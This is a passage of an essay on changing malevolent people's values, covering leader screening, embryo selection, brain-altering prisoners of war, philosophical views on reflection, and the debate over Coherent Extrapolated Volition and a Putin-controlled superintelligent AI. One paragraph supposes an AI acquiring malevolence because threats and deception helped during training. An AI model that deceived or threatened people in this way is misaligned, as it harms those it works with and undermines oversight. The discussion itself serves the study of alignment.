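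Even a good test would wrongly flag many people, because very malevolent people are rare. Suppose 1,000 people want high office and 20 of them are dangerously malevolent. The test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 18 malevolent people and 49 others, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags will not be dangerously malevolent. It will also miss 2 people who are.

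That would be a scandalous way to decide who goes to prison, but it might be a tolerable way to decide whom to investigate further before giving them control of an army, since nobody has a right to be president. Althaus and Baumann compare screening with a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators read a person's psychiatric records and interview former spouses, an intrusion few people would accept for an ordinary job.

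They think a trusted test could also help people act on their suspicions. Many people suspected that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but an accusation without objective evidence looked like slander and could be dangerous to make. If a test result were published, everyone would know it and know that others knew it too.

However, Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could misuse such a test to brand their opponents as psychopaths. They also raise the possibility that some voters want a leader who is at least moderately malevolent. So screening would need independent courts and a free press to work properly, and a country that has both is already fairly well protected. Althaus and Baumann also suggest strengthening these protections, for example by promoting democracy and reducing political instability, since revolutions help ruthless people rise to power.

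### Choosing which children are born

Althaus and Baumann consider selecting embryos because, according to research they cite, genes account for roughly 30% to 50% of the differences in adult personality, while the upbringing that siblings share accounts for about 5% to 25%. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate how strongly someone is likely to develop a trait. Parents choosing among several embryos could avoid any that scored above, say, the 99th percentile for malevolent traits. This would reduce the number of extreme cases but hardly change the average.

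They do not recommend genetic enhancement in general. They argue that if people start using it anyway, especially to create extraordinarily intelligent children, it would be important to also select against malevolence, because the harm a brilliant sadist could do might outweigh any benefit from his intelligence.

They name serious dangers. A government might call rebelliousness an "antisocial tendency" and breed it out. Too much trust could make people easy to exploit, and a little narcissism or Machiavellianism may be useful in a politician. They think that changing the average by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good, and that campaigning publicly for such selection would be premature. Selecting for personality is also probably difficult, because much of the genetic influence doesn't come from variants whose effects simply add up.

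Embryo selection would also take decades to affect who governs, and it would not make any bad person good. If parents choose a different embryo, a different person is born instead of the future tyrant.

### Tyrants with copied brains or advanced AI

Althaus and Baumann worry most about malevolent people with technology that doesn't yet exist, such as whole brain emulation, which would scan a person's brain and reproduce it on a computer. If such copies came to dominate the economy, the first few people copied could have enormous influence, so Althaus and Baumann think it crucial to screen them. But even if the first copies were kind, competition might later favour ruthless ones.

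Their other example is artificial intelligence powerful enough to transform society. A reckless person in charge of developing it might ignore warning signs. Some AI safety proposals rely on human feedback to teach the AI what to do, so the people who give that feedback would need screening too. Althaus and Baumann add that an AI might develop something like malevolence by itself if threats and deception proved useful during its training.

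The worst possibility they describe is permanent tyranny. Stalin died in 1953, and his successors killed far fewer people. With an obedient AI and a way to copy his mind, he might never have needed a successor, and nobody would have been left to restrain him.

### Does tyranny come from the tyrant's character?

If a tyrant's character is the main cause of the harm he does, changing it could save millions of lives. Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and ruled through a similar system, yet did much less harm. If Stalin had lost his cruelty in 1930, he might have closed some of the camps and spared his old comrades, but only if his subordinates had kept obeying him.

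A rival explanation is incentives. In one version, which political scientists call selectorate theory, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power affects how he treats everyone else. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. If 100 generals and officials keep him in power, he can give each $10 million. If he needs five million voters, he can give each only $200, so he would do better to build roads and hospitals that all of them can use. The ruler with 100 supporters may steal and repress even if he isn't especially cruel, because otherwise his supporters will replace him with someone who pays them better.

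On this account, altering the ruler alone might achieve little. If he became kind, freed his political prisoners and spent the generals' money on clinics, the generals might replace him within a month. If he foresaw this, he might reluctantly decide that he had to keep paying them and keep some of the prisons. The incentives would also have shaped who became ruler. People who hesitate to betray their friends tend to lose violent struggles for power, and removing one ruthless man would leave the next ruler to emerge from the same kind of struggle.

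History gives some support to both explanations. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and hardliners in Gorbachev's government tried to overthrow him in 1991. But by then both men had changed the Soviet Union a great deal. Even a ruler who stays in power only a few years after his operation could release prisoners or hold elections, and his successor might find some of this hard to reverse.

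Advanced technology could make a dictator's character matter more than it does now. Today he depends on soldiers and police who may refuse his orders. If machines did their work, he would need almost nobody's support, so he could be as kind or as cruel as he liked.

Sincere fanaticism is a third explanation. Althaus and Baumann accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. A fanatical ruler kills because he thinks a better world requires it. Making him less selfish would do no good, and making him less sadistic might stop him from watching executions but not from ordering them. Surgeons would have to change his beliefs. Even then, he would govern through a party that still held his old beliefs, and his comrades would probably denounce him as a traitor.

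Althaus and Baumann reply that ideology and character are hard to separate. In the studies they cite, people with malevolent traits are more likely to support political violence and extremist views, and a malevolent leader can make an existing doctrine worse, as Stalin and Mao did. Yet malevolent people can also be sincere. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before it could give him any power. Curing such a man's cruelty might leave the convictions that had served to justify it, and nobody can say how much killing those convictions would still have led to. (Whether he would give them up after thinking more clearly is a further question.)

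Altering a ruler's brain therefore seems best understood as one way of replacing him. Altering it does the most good when he is crueler than his position or his cause requires. When the generals or the party also want the killing, someone has to change them too or take away their power.

### Altering captured enemies

Captured soldiers are much easier to treat than rulers because they are already in custody. BioEdge's *Will brainwashing make a comeback?* describes a proposal by Blake Hereth, a bioethicist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, to force moral neuroenhancement on prisoners of war who fought for an unjust cause. Its example is a fanatical Islamic State soldier who has killed several Americans. His captors are not allowed to execute him on the spot, and he will kill again if they release him. Hereth argues that altering him could even be obligatory, because it would save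 his life and those of his future victims.

The Geneva Conventions forbid medical experiments on a prisoner of war unless his medical treatment justifies them and they are in his interest. Hereth replies that the brain intervention is in the prisoner's interest because it will make him a better person. But his medical treatment must also justify it, and being wrong about a war isn't an illness, so changing his mind is hardly medical treatment.

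Hereth also says that improving enemy combatants is "less bad than killing them". This is true, but captors have no right to kill combatants who have surrendered. The alternative to improving them is to keep them prisoner, perhaps for a very long time, and some might prefer even that to losing the beliefs they fought for.

The proposal covers only soldiers who fought unjustly, so someone has to decide who they are. Hereth concedes that states go to war without being able to know whether their wars are just. If so, states also cannot know which prisoners they may alter. The Islamic State was certain its cause was just, and it could have used the same argument to justify altering captured Americans.

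Captors could avoid some of this difficulty by restricting the procedure to prisoners whom an impartial court had convicted of crimes such as massacring civilians, which are wrong whichever side is right about the war. But they would then be treating convicted criminals and would have to meet all the conditions for doing so. This restriction would also exclude most enemy soldiers, who have only fought other soldiers.

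Hereth foresees that the enemy might also use the technique, and suggests giving soldiers on the just side an "Advance Directive Implant", which would kill them if their superiors learned they had been captured. Both sides would presumably issue the implants, since each would believe its cause was just. Commanders would then have a reason to kill their own captured soldiers, even though the technique was meant to save prisoners' lives.

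## Would knowledge, intelligence or reflection make a bad person's values good?

Captors who operated on a fanatical prisoner of war to change his values would be choosing his new values for him. They could instead correct his false beliefs, help him think more clearly, give him years to reflect, and let him decide which values to keep. But he might not end up any kinder.

The difference between rewriting a fanatic's values and improving his thinking, like the difference between direct and indirect moral enhancement, doesn't depend on whether anyone uses a drug, since constant propaganda could rewrite his values too. Better thinking might make him more dangerous while he remained a fanatic, but suppose he can't hurt anyone in the meantime and has as long as he likes to think. We might naturally hope that he would eventually see what was wrong with his cause.

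This hope is reasonable for the believer if he kills people because he thinks they are plotting to destroy his country, since he could find out that they aren't. The callous man is a harder case because he may have no false belief to correct.

### Would fully rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith gave a general reason to hope that knowledge and reflection would improve a bad person's values. He holds that a person has a reason to do something if he would want himself to do it after becoming fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has reasoned well about his desires, for example by dropping one that doesn't fit with the rest. Smith thinks that when people argue about reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If that assumption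 is true, and fully rational people would oppose torture, a torturer who became fully rational would want to stop.

Smith accepts that the assumption could be false, in which case nobody would have reasons of this kind. His evidence for it is that moral argument has already produced a lot of agreement, for example about slavery and democracy. This gives the assumption some support, but some defenders of slavery gave up their slaves because they lost a war, not because they were persuaded. Many others had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and many already cared about justice, so their critics had something to appeal to.

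Bernard Williams denied that everyone has a reason to be kind. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead him to it from what he already cares about. Such reasoning can correct mistaken beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink a glass of petrol, even if he thinks it is gin. But Williams also imagines a man who treats his wife badly and says he doesn't care when told he ought to be nicer to her. If nothing he cares about would lead him to treat her better, Williams concludes that he has no reason to. Other people can still call him cruel and protect his wife from him, but they can't accuse him of reasoning badly.

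Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street discuss the extreme case, an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs and his desires don't conflict. He has imagined his victims' pain in detail, and he has thought about his life for as long as thinking could make any difference. He still wants to torture people. Street accepts that he has reason to do so, because she thinks a person's reasons depend on what that person values.

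Some followers of Kant would look for a mistake in Caligula's thinking. Gibbard used Caligula as an objection to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and that consistency then requires them to value everyone else's. Caligula could answer that his own pain matters to him because it is his, and that he has never claimed that everyone's pain matters. This answer is monstrous, but it is hard to find a contradiction in it.

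Moral realists, who think some things are wrong whatever anyone wants, can say that Caligula is mistaken about morality. But this doesn't let them predict that he will change, unless they also think that enough reflection always reveals moral truths. So people who disagree about whether his cruelty is a mistake could still agree that more thinking wouldn't cure him.

An imaginary Caligula doesn't show how many cruel people are like him. Real cruel people seldom have such consistent values. A real ruler may love his daughter, want his subjects to admire him, and feel ashamed of a massacre he ordered when he was frightened. Each of these gives him a starting point for reasoning.

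### Why people who design AI ask this question

Anyone who built an AI much more intelligent than humans would have to give it values to act on, a problem called value loading. Writing down the values of one time and place would be risky, because later generations would have to live with the result. Arbital's reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* imagines that the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle.

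The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI should instead predict what people would want under better conditions, and act on that. His proposal, CEV for short, starts from people as they are and asks what they would want if four things were true:

- They knew more. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a better-informed Fred would ask for box B.
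- They thought faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but he really just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, the plan would horrify him.
- They had grown up farther together, so that the prediction allows for how people influence one another.

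The AI would then act only where these improved wishes agreed. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, so the AI should prevent it, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. A strong preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

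### Why include bad people?

CEV would include the callous man, the believer and the ruler along with everyone else. Yudkowsky's main reason is fairness. The programmers would be ordinary people with no right to a larger vote than anyone else. If they took one, others would have a motive to fight them for control of the machine.

He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who are building such an AI and fear that they may be making moral mistakes they can't see. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American in the same position. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless. They could instead tell him to rely on what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world in his calculation, not only Americans. But then they should follow the same advice themselves.

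Some people object that most of humanity is too rotten to include in CEV. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who calls humanity rotten is comparing it with something better, which is itself an idea in a human mind. He wants CEV to use the ability to form such ideas. This is a good reply to someone who thinks goodness has to come from outside humanity, but it doesn't show that most people would choose the better thing.

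Yudkowsky concedes that if only a fifth of people would turn out nice, the others might vote for a rule that let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. The voters would lose nothing, because the victims wouldn't exist yet. He suggests that the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

In a longer check described on Arbital, the AI would first work out everyone's CEV, then check whether the project's contributors would accept the result after the same kind of improvement. If not, it would repeat the calculation without any part of a person's reasoning that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors would get a second vote, and if they rejected this result too, the AI would shut down. A person whose wishes were left out of the second calculation would have little reason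 to call it unfair, since he would have ignored everyone else's wishes.

Even a small cruel minority could do great damage under the wrong voting system. In one scheme, people bargain with one another, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding the flaw in this scheme. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Everyone else then faces a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100, which averages −0.01. That is slightly worse than having no future, so they would give the 1% nearly anything to avoid the lottery. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the lottery as a starting point.

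A simpler precaution would be to start with a small group of people who seem likely to turn out well, such as Nobel Prize-winning scientists. The AI would need detailed knowledge of a few hundred minds instead of billions, and similar people would probably agree on more. If the welfare of everyone who will ever live is at stake, leaving most living people out of the first step might seem a minor injustice, especially if the group could decide to include them later.

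But a talent for physics is poor evidence of kindness, and CEV is already based on what people would want if they were cleverer. A few hundred successful people with similar lives may share a blind spot that a larger group would correct. Every government and religion would also have its own list of the best people, which would cause the fight Yudkowsky hoped to prevent.

### If one ruler chose for everyone

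A single ruler might gain control of such an AI before anyone organised a vote. In the LessWrong post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) asked what would happen if the AI did whatever Putin would want after learning anything he liked and making himself wiser. Habryka claims that the great majority of humans, including those whom others call evil, would want a world full of happy people living in recognisably human ways. He doesn't extend this claim to all minds, and he expects most animals and AI systems to end up with values far from ours.

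Habryka argues partly that a dictator who could lose power has to pay his allies and crush his rivals whatever he prefers, but a ruler whom nobody could remove would not have to. He doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals for its own sake. Putin also has friends, and almost certainly people he loves. Habryka adds that people exaggerate the wickedness of foreign leaders, and that someone needs competence more than cruelty to reach the top.

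He then considers how such a future might still contain enormous suffering. The suffering could be a side effect, as when farmers make animals suffer to produce meat. Habryka argues that the most efficient way to make meat would be to grow muscle and fat without a conscious cow. And where suffering was easy to avoid, even a tiny concern about it would lead a ruler to avoid it.

Revenge is a more serious possibility. If Putin hated Bob, he might have Bob tortured forever. But even thousands of such victims would be few compared with the trillions of people who might live well. To ruin the future as a whole, Putin would have to create new people to torture, and hating Bob doesn't obviously give him a reason to do that. Habryka concludes that Putin's values, after reflection, would probably produce something far better than an empty universe. Habryka would still prefer to include many people,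 and he doesn't want to reward anyone who endangers humanity to win a race for control.

### Sadism, deserved suffering and selfishness

Many commenters on Habryka's post disagreed. Thane Ruthenis argued that some people enjoy terrorising others, which is different from enjoying their admiration. If a ruler had this taste, people's suffering would be the purpose of the world he built. Ruthenis thought extinction would be better, on balance, than putting Putin in charge of such an AI.

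One reader hoped that a sadist might be satisfied with the feeling of power, which the AI could give him without any victims. That might work for someone who cares only about his own pleasure, but many people want things to be true, not just to feel true. A father wants his children to be safe, and wouldn't be content with a drug that made him feel they were. A sadist could insist on real victims, and Habryka himself doubted that most people would settle for the feeling.

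Belief in deserved suffering could survive reflection too. Ruthenis gave the example of religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka thought that hardly anyone in power would keep such a belief after learning everything there is to know. That is a good answer if a zealot wants sinners in hell only because God wants them there, since he should change his mind if he learns that there is no God. But Ruthenis replied that the zealot might have come to see hell as part of a just world. Learning that there is no God would then make no difference to him, because his idea of justice is not a prediction that evidence could refute.

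Another commenter doubted that hatred of Bob would stay limited. A man obsessed with Bob may feel that no amount of pain is enough, and start making copies of him when the original can't suffer any more. Habryka thought that anyone who reflected on this obsession would recognise it as a compulsion and want to be rid of it. The commenter answered that the man might protect his hatred because he realised that losing it would spare Bob. This seems the better argument, since a man can hate someone without wishing he hated him less, unlike the many addicts who wish they didn't want the drug.

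The hardest case for Habryka is a connoisseur of cruelty, who would look for new ways to hurt people as others look for new music, and so would always have a reason to create more victims. Habryka conceded that the argument about Bob doesn't cover such a person, but he thought such people were extremely rare and put the chance that Putin is one at about 3%.

A ruler who was merely selfish might also create little of value. He could store nearly all his resources to keep himself alive as long as possible, and maintain a small court whose members lived and died at his whim. Habryka pointed out that most people want children, and want those children to have children, so their descendants would eventually populate a great deal of space. But many kings have had children and still treated other people's children badly.

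Some historical evidence also counts against Habryka's account of motive. One commenter observed that Stalin and the Kim family in North Korea became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. If their cruelty had only been a way to keep power, they should have needed it less. Habryka could reply that they never felt safe. But someone who has had to be ruthless for thirty years may come to value ruthlessness for itself, and might not give it up once the danger has passed.

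Finally, Putin might not reflect at all. Zach Stein-Perlman, who said he had no strong view, suggested that Putin might avoid questioning his important convictions even with an obedient AI to help him. Habryka found it hard to believe that a competent man with thousands of years ahead of him would never choose to become wiser. But, as another reader noted, Putin could become much more intelligent without examining his values, and might even make them permanent, since that would serve the values he has now. Habryka accepted that most realistic ways for Putin to gain such power would go worse than the one Habryka had described.

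### Small preferences and vast resources

People who agree about how a ruler behaves today can still disagree completely about what he would do with unlimited wealth. As a toy example, suppose he controls 1,000,000 units of resources. Each of the first 1,000 units he spends on himself is worth 1 point to him. Beyond that, spending on himself is worth nothing, because he already has everything he wants for himself. The table shows how four such rulers would spend the million.

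| What else the ruler wants | On himself | On other people's good | On cruelty | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help others, worth 0.001 points per unit without limit | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, and to hurt others, worth 0.002 points per unit without limit | 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 | 0 |
| To help others as above, and to hurt Bob, worth 0.5 points per unit up to 10 units | 1,000 | 998,990 | 10 | 0 |
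| Nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 999,000 |

If each ruler had only 1,000 units, all four would spend everything on themselves, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them. With a million, the first ruler would spend 99.9% on kindness, even though his kindness is faint. The second is just as kind but likes cruelty slightly more, so he would spend the same 99.9% on cruelty. The third hates Bob hundreds of times more intensely than he cares about anyone else, but he would still do far more good than harm because his hatred has a limit. Habryka expects most people to be like the first or third ruler, while his critics worry about the second and fourth.

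The second ruler spends nothing on kindness only because neither of his preferences weakens as he spends more on it. If doubling his spending on either one halved the value to him of an extra unit, he would spend 333,000 of the 999,000 units on kindness and 666,000 on cruelty. People would disagree about whether that mixed world was better than an empty one.

Much of the argument about Putin depends on how they would answer. Suppose Habryka's 3% is the chance that Putin would create a future full of torture, and that he would otherwise create a good one, with a value of 1. If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, the expected value is 0.97 − 0.03, or 0.94, which is nearly as good as a guaranteed good future. If it is 100 times as bad, as in Cederborg's case, the expected value is 0.97 − 3, or −2.03, and having no future at all would be better. One commenter went further, and would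 prefer no future to a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible. Someone with that view could accept everything Habryka believes about Putin's psychology and still reject his conclusion.

### Does it matter what he learns first?

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka posted on 6 May 2026, accepts that Putin may not be exceptional but denies that almost everyone would turn out well. Its author guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would keep hurting others even after they had nothing left to fear. Others might destroy what is valuable without being cruel. For example, someone who believes death gives life meaning might make everyone mortal.

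The author also argues that the result could depend on the order in which a person gains new abilities. Suppose Hitler gains perfect knowledge and the power to alter his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that Jews did not cause the things he blamed them for, and gives up his anti-Semitism in embarrassment. If the power comes first, he may worry that he will one day lose his convictions, and make them permanent before he gains the knowledge.

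One reader replied that it would be irrational for Hitler to make his hatred permanent. If he hated Jews because he thought they caused other evils, his hatred served some further purpose, and he would gain nothing by making it permanent. That is true, but Hitler might not know which of his convictions rested on mistakes, so he might not see which ones he should leave open to change. Another reader thought an AI adviser would warn him, and it probably would if he asked.

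Yudkowsky's original proposal allows for some of this. He called the unpredictability of a person's improved wishes "spread", and he wanted the AI to keep options open where the spread was large. An AI that predicted a kind Hitler if his wishes were improved in one way and a cruel Hitler if they were improved in another should therefore hesitate to act on the wishes of either. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't tell us which of them, if either, shows what Hitler really wanted.

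The callous man presents a simpler problem. Even if he could make himself care about other people, he might see no reason to. A commenter on the answering post was more hopeful, arguing that such a man would still want the freedom to think new thoughts, and might start to care as the anger and fear left over from a hard life faded. The commenter informally surveyed hereditary rulers who lived under little pressure and judged that about half had ruled fairly well, while the rest had listened to the nobles around them and ignored everyone else. This suggests that comfort alone doesn't reliably make people kind.

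The same commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and perhaps 10% of those likely to gain absolute power. Another reader thought that fewer than 5% of people would want suffering on a large scale after reflection. The first two guesses are about people's current traits and the third is about what they would want after reflection. Nobody has measured any of them. Psychologists can give people a questionnaire about sadism, but they can't find out what the same people would want after very long reflection.

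### When does an idealisation become a rewrite?

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), raises a more general difficulty. A person can be idealised in many ways, which may lead to different results, and there may be nothing about him that settles which result has authority. Someone who wants to follow his ideal self therefore has to choose which ideal self to trust, and he has only his current values to choose with.

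Even an apparently harmless improvement can involve such a choice. Arbital includes better self-control among the conditions of CEV, but notes that this raises the question of which part of a person should control which. A sadist with a bad conscience could use his new self-control to resist his cruelty or to silence his conscience.

If we defined a person's ideal self as a version of him without cruelty, everyone's ideal self would be kind, even Caligula's. But this would be true by definition, so it wouldn't show that knowledge, intelligence or reflection makes anyone's values better. Yudkowsky considers a form of CEV that would extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. He asks how the programmers decided that compassion was the good one, and prefers to rely on people's own wish to be better.

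That preference suggests testing a change against what the person already wants and believes. Taking away Fred's hatred of Steve is an idealisation, because Fred already hopes to outgrow it and it conflicts with his belief about killing. Taking away Caligula's love of torture would be a rewrite, because nothing he wants or believes counts against it. Most cruel people are somewhere in between. A man who is ashamed of hitting his children but proud of hitting prisoners has one attitude that supports removing his cruelty and another that opposes it, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each.

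New information can also be hard to classify. The callous man may never have grasped what pain is like for the people he hurts. If a treatment made him grasp it and he then stopped hurting them, he would have learned something and changed his mind, which looks like revision. But a sadist may understand his victims' pain very well and enjoy it for that reason. If doctors had to make him dislike it, they would be giving him a new value.

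A long series of small changes causes a different problem, which LessWrong readers know as "Murder-Gandhi". Gandhi agrees to become very slightly less opposed to violence in return for some benefit. This makes the next such offer a little easier to accept, and after enough of them he is a murderer. He chose each step, but the original Gandhi would have hated the result. One reader suggested keeping a copy of the original self, who would have to approve every major change. This would protect Gandhi, but it would also let a torturer veto his own reform.

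Whole brain emulation could make it easier to rewrite people's values, and easier for people to revise their own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that engineers might adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. He leaves open whether they could do this precisely enough to keep the emulation safe as it became far more intelligent. A drug that made the copied ruler less fond of power would rewrite his values unless he already wished to be less fond of it, and the same would be true of a drug given to his original brain.

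The engineers could also get a kind ruler without altering his motives themselves. Suppose they ran 1,000 copies of him, gave each the same facts in a different order, and let it think undisturbed. If 990 stayed ruthless and 10 became kind, the engineers could put one of the kind ones in charge. That copy would have revised his own values honestly, but the engineers would still have chosen the outcome. Yudkowsky saw a similar temptation in CEV. He would let programmers try perhaps three versions, but thought it would be cheating to keep trying until they liked the result.

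Protecting the ruler's subjects might be a good enough reason to choose the kind copy. But the engineers couldn't honestly claim to have found out what the ruler really wanted, because 990 copies of him with the same memories and facts wanted something else. They would also have to decide what to do with those 990, who might be as conscious as he was.
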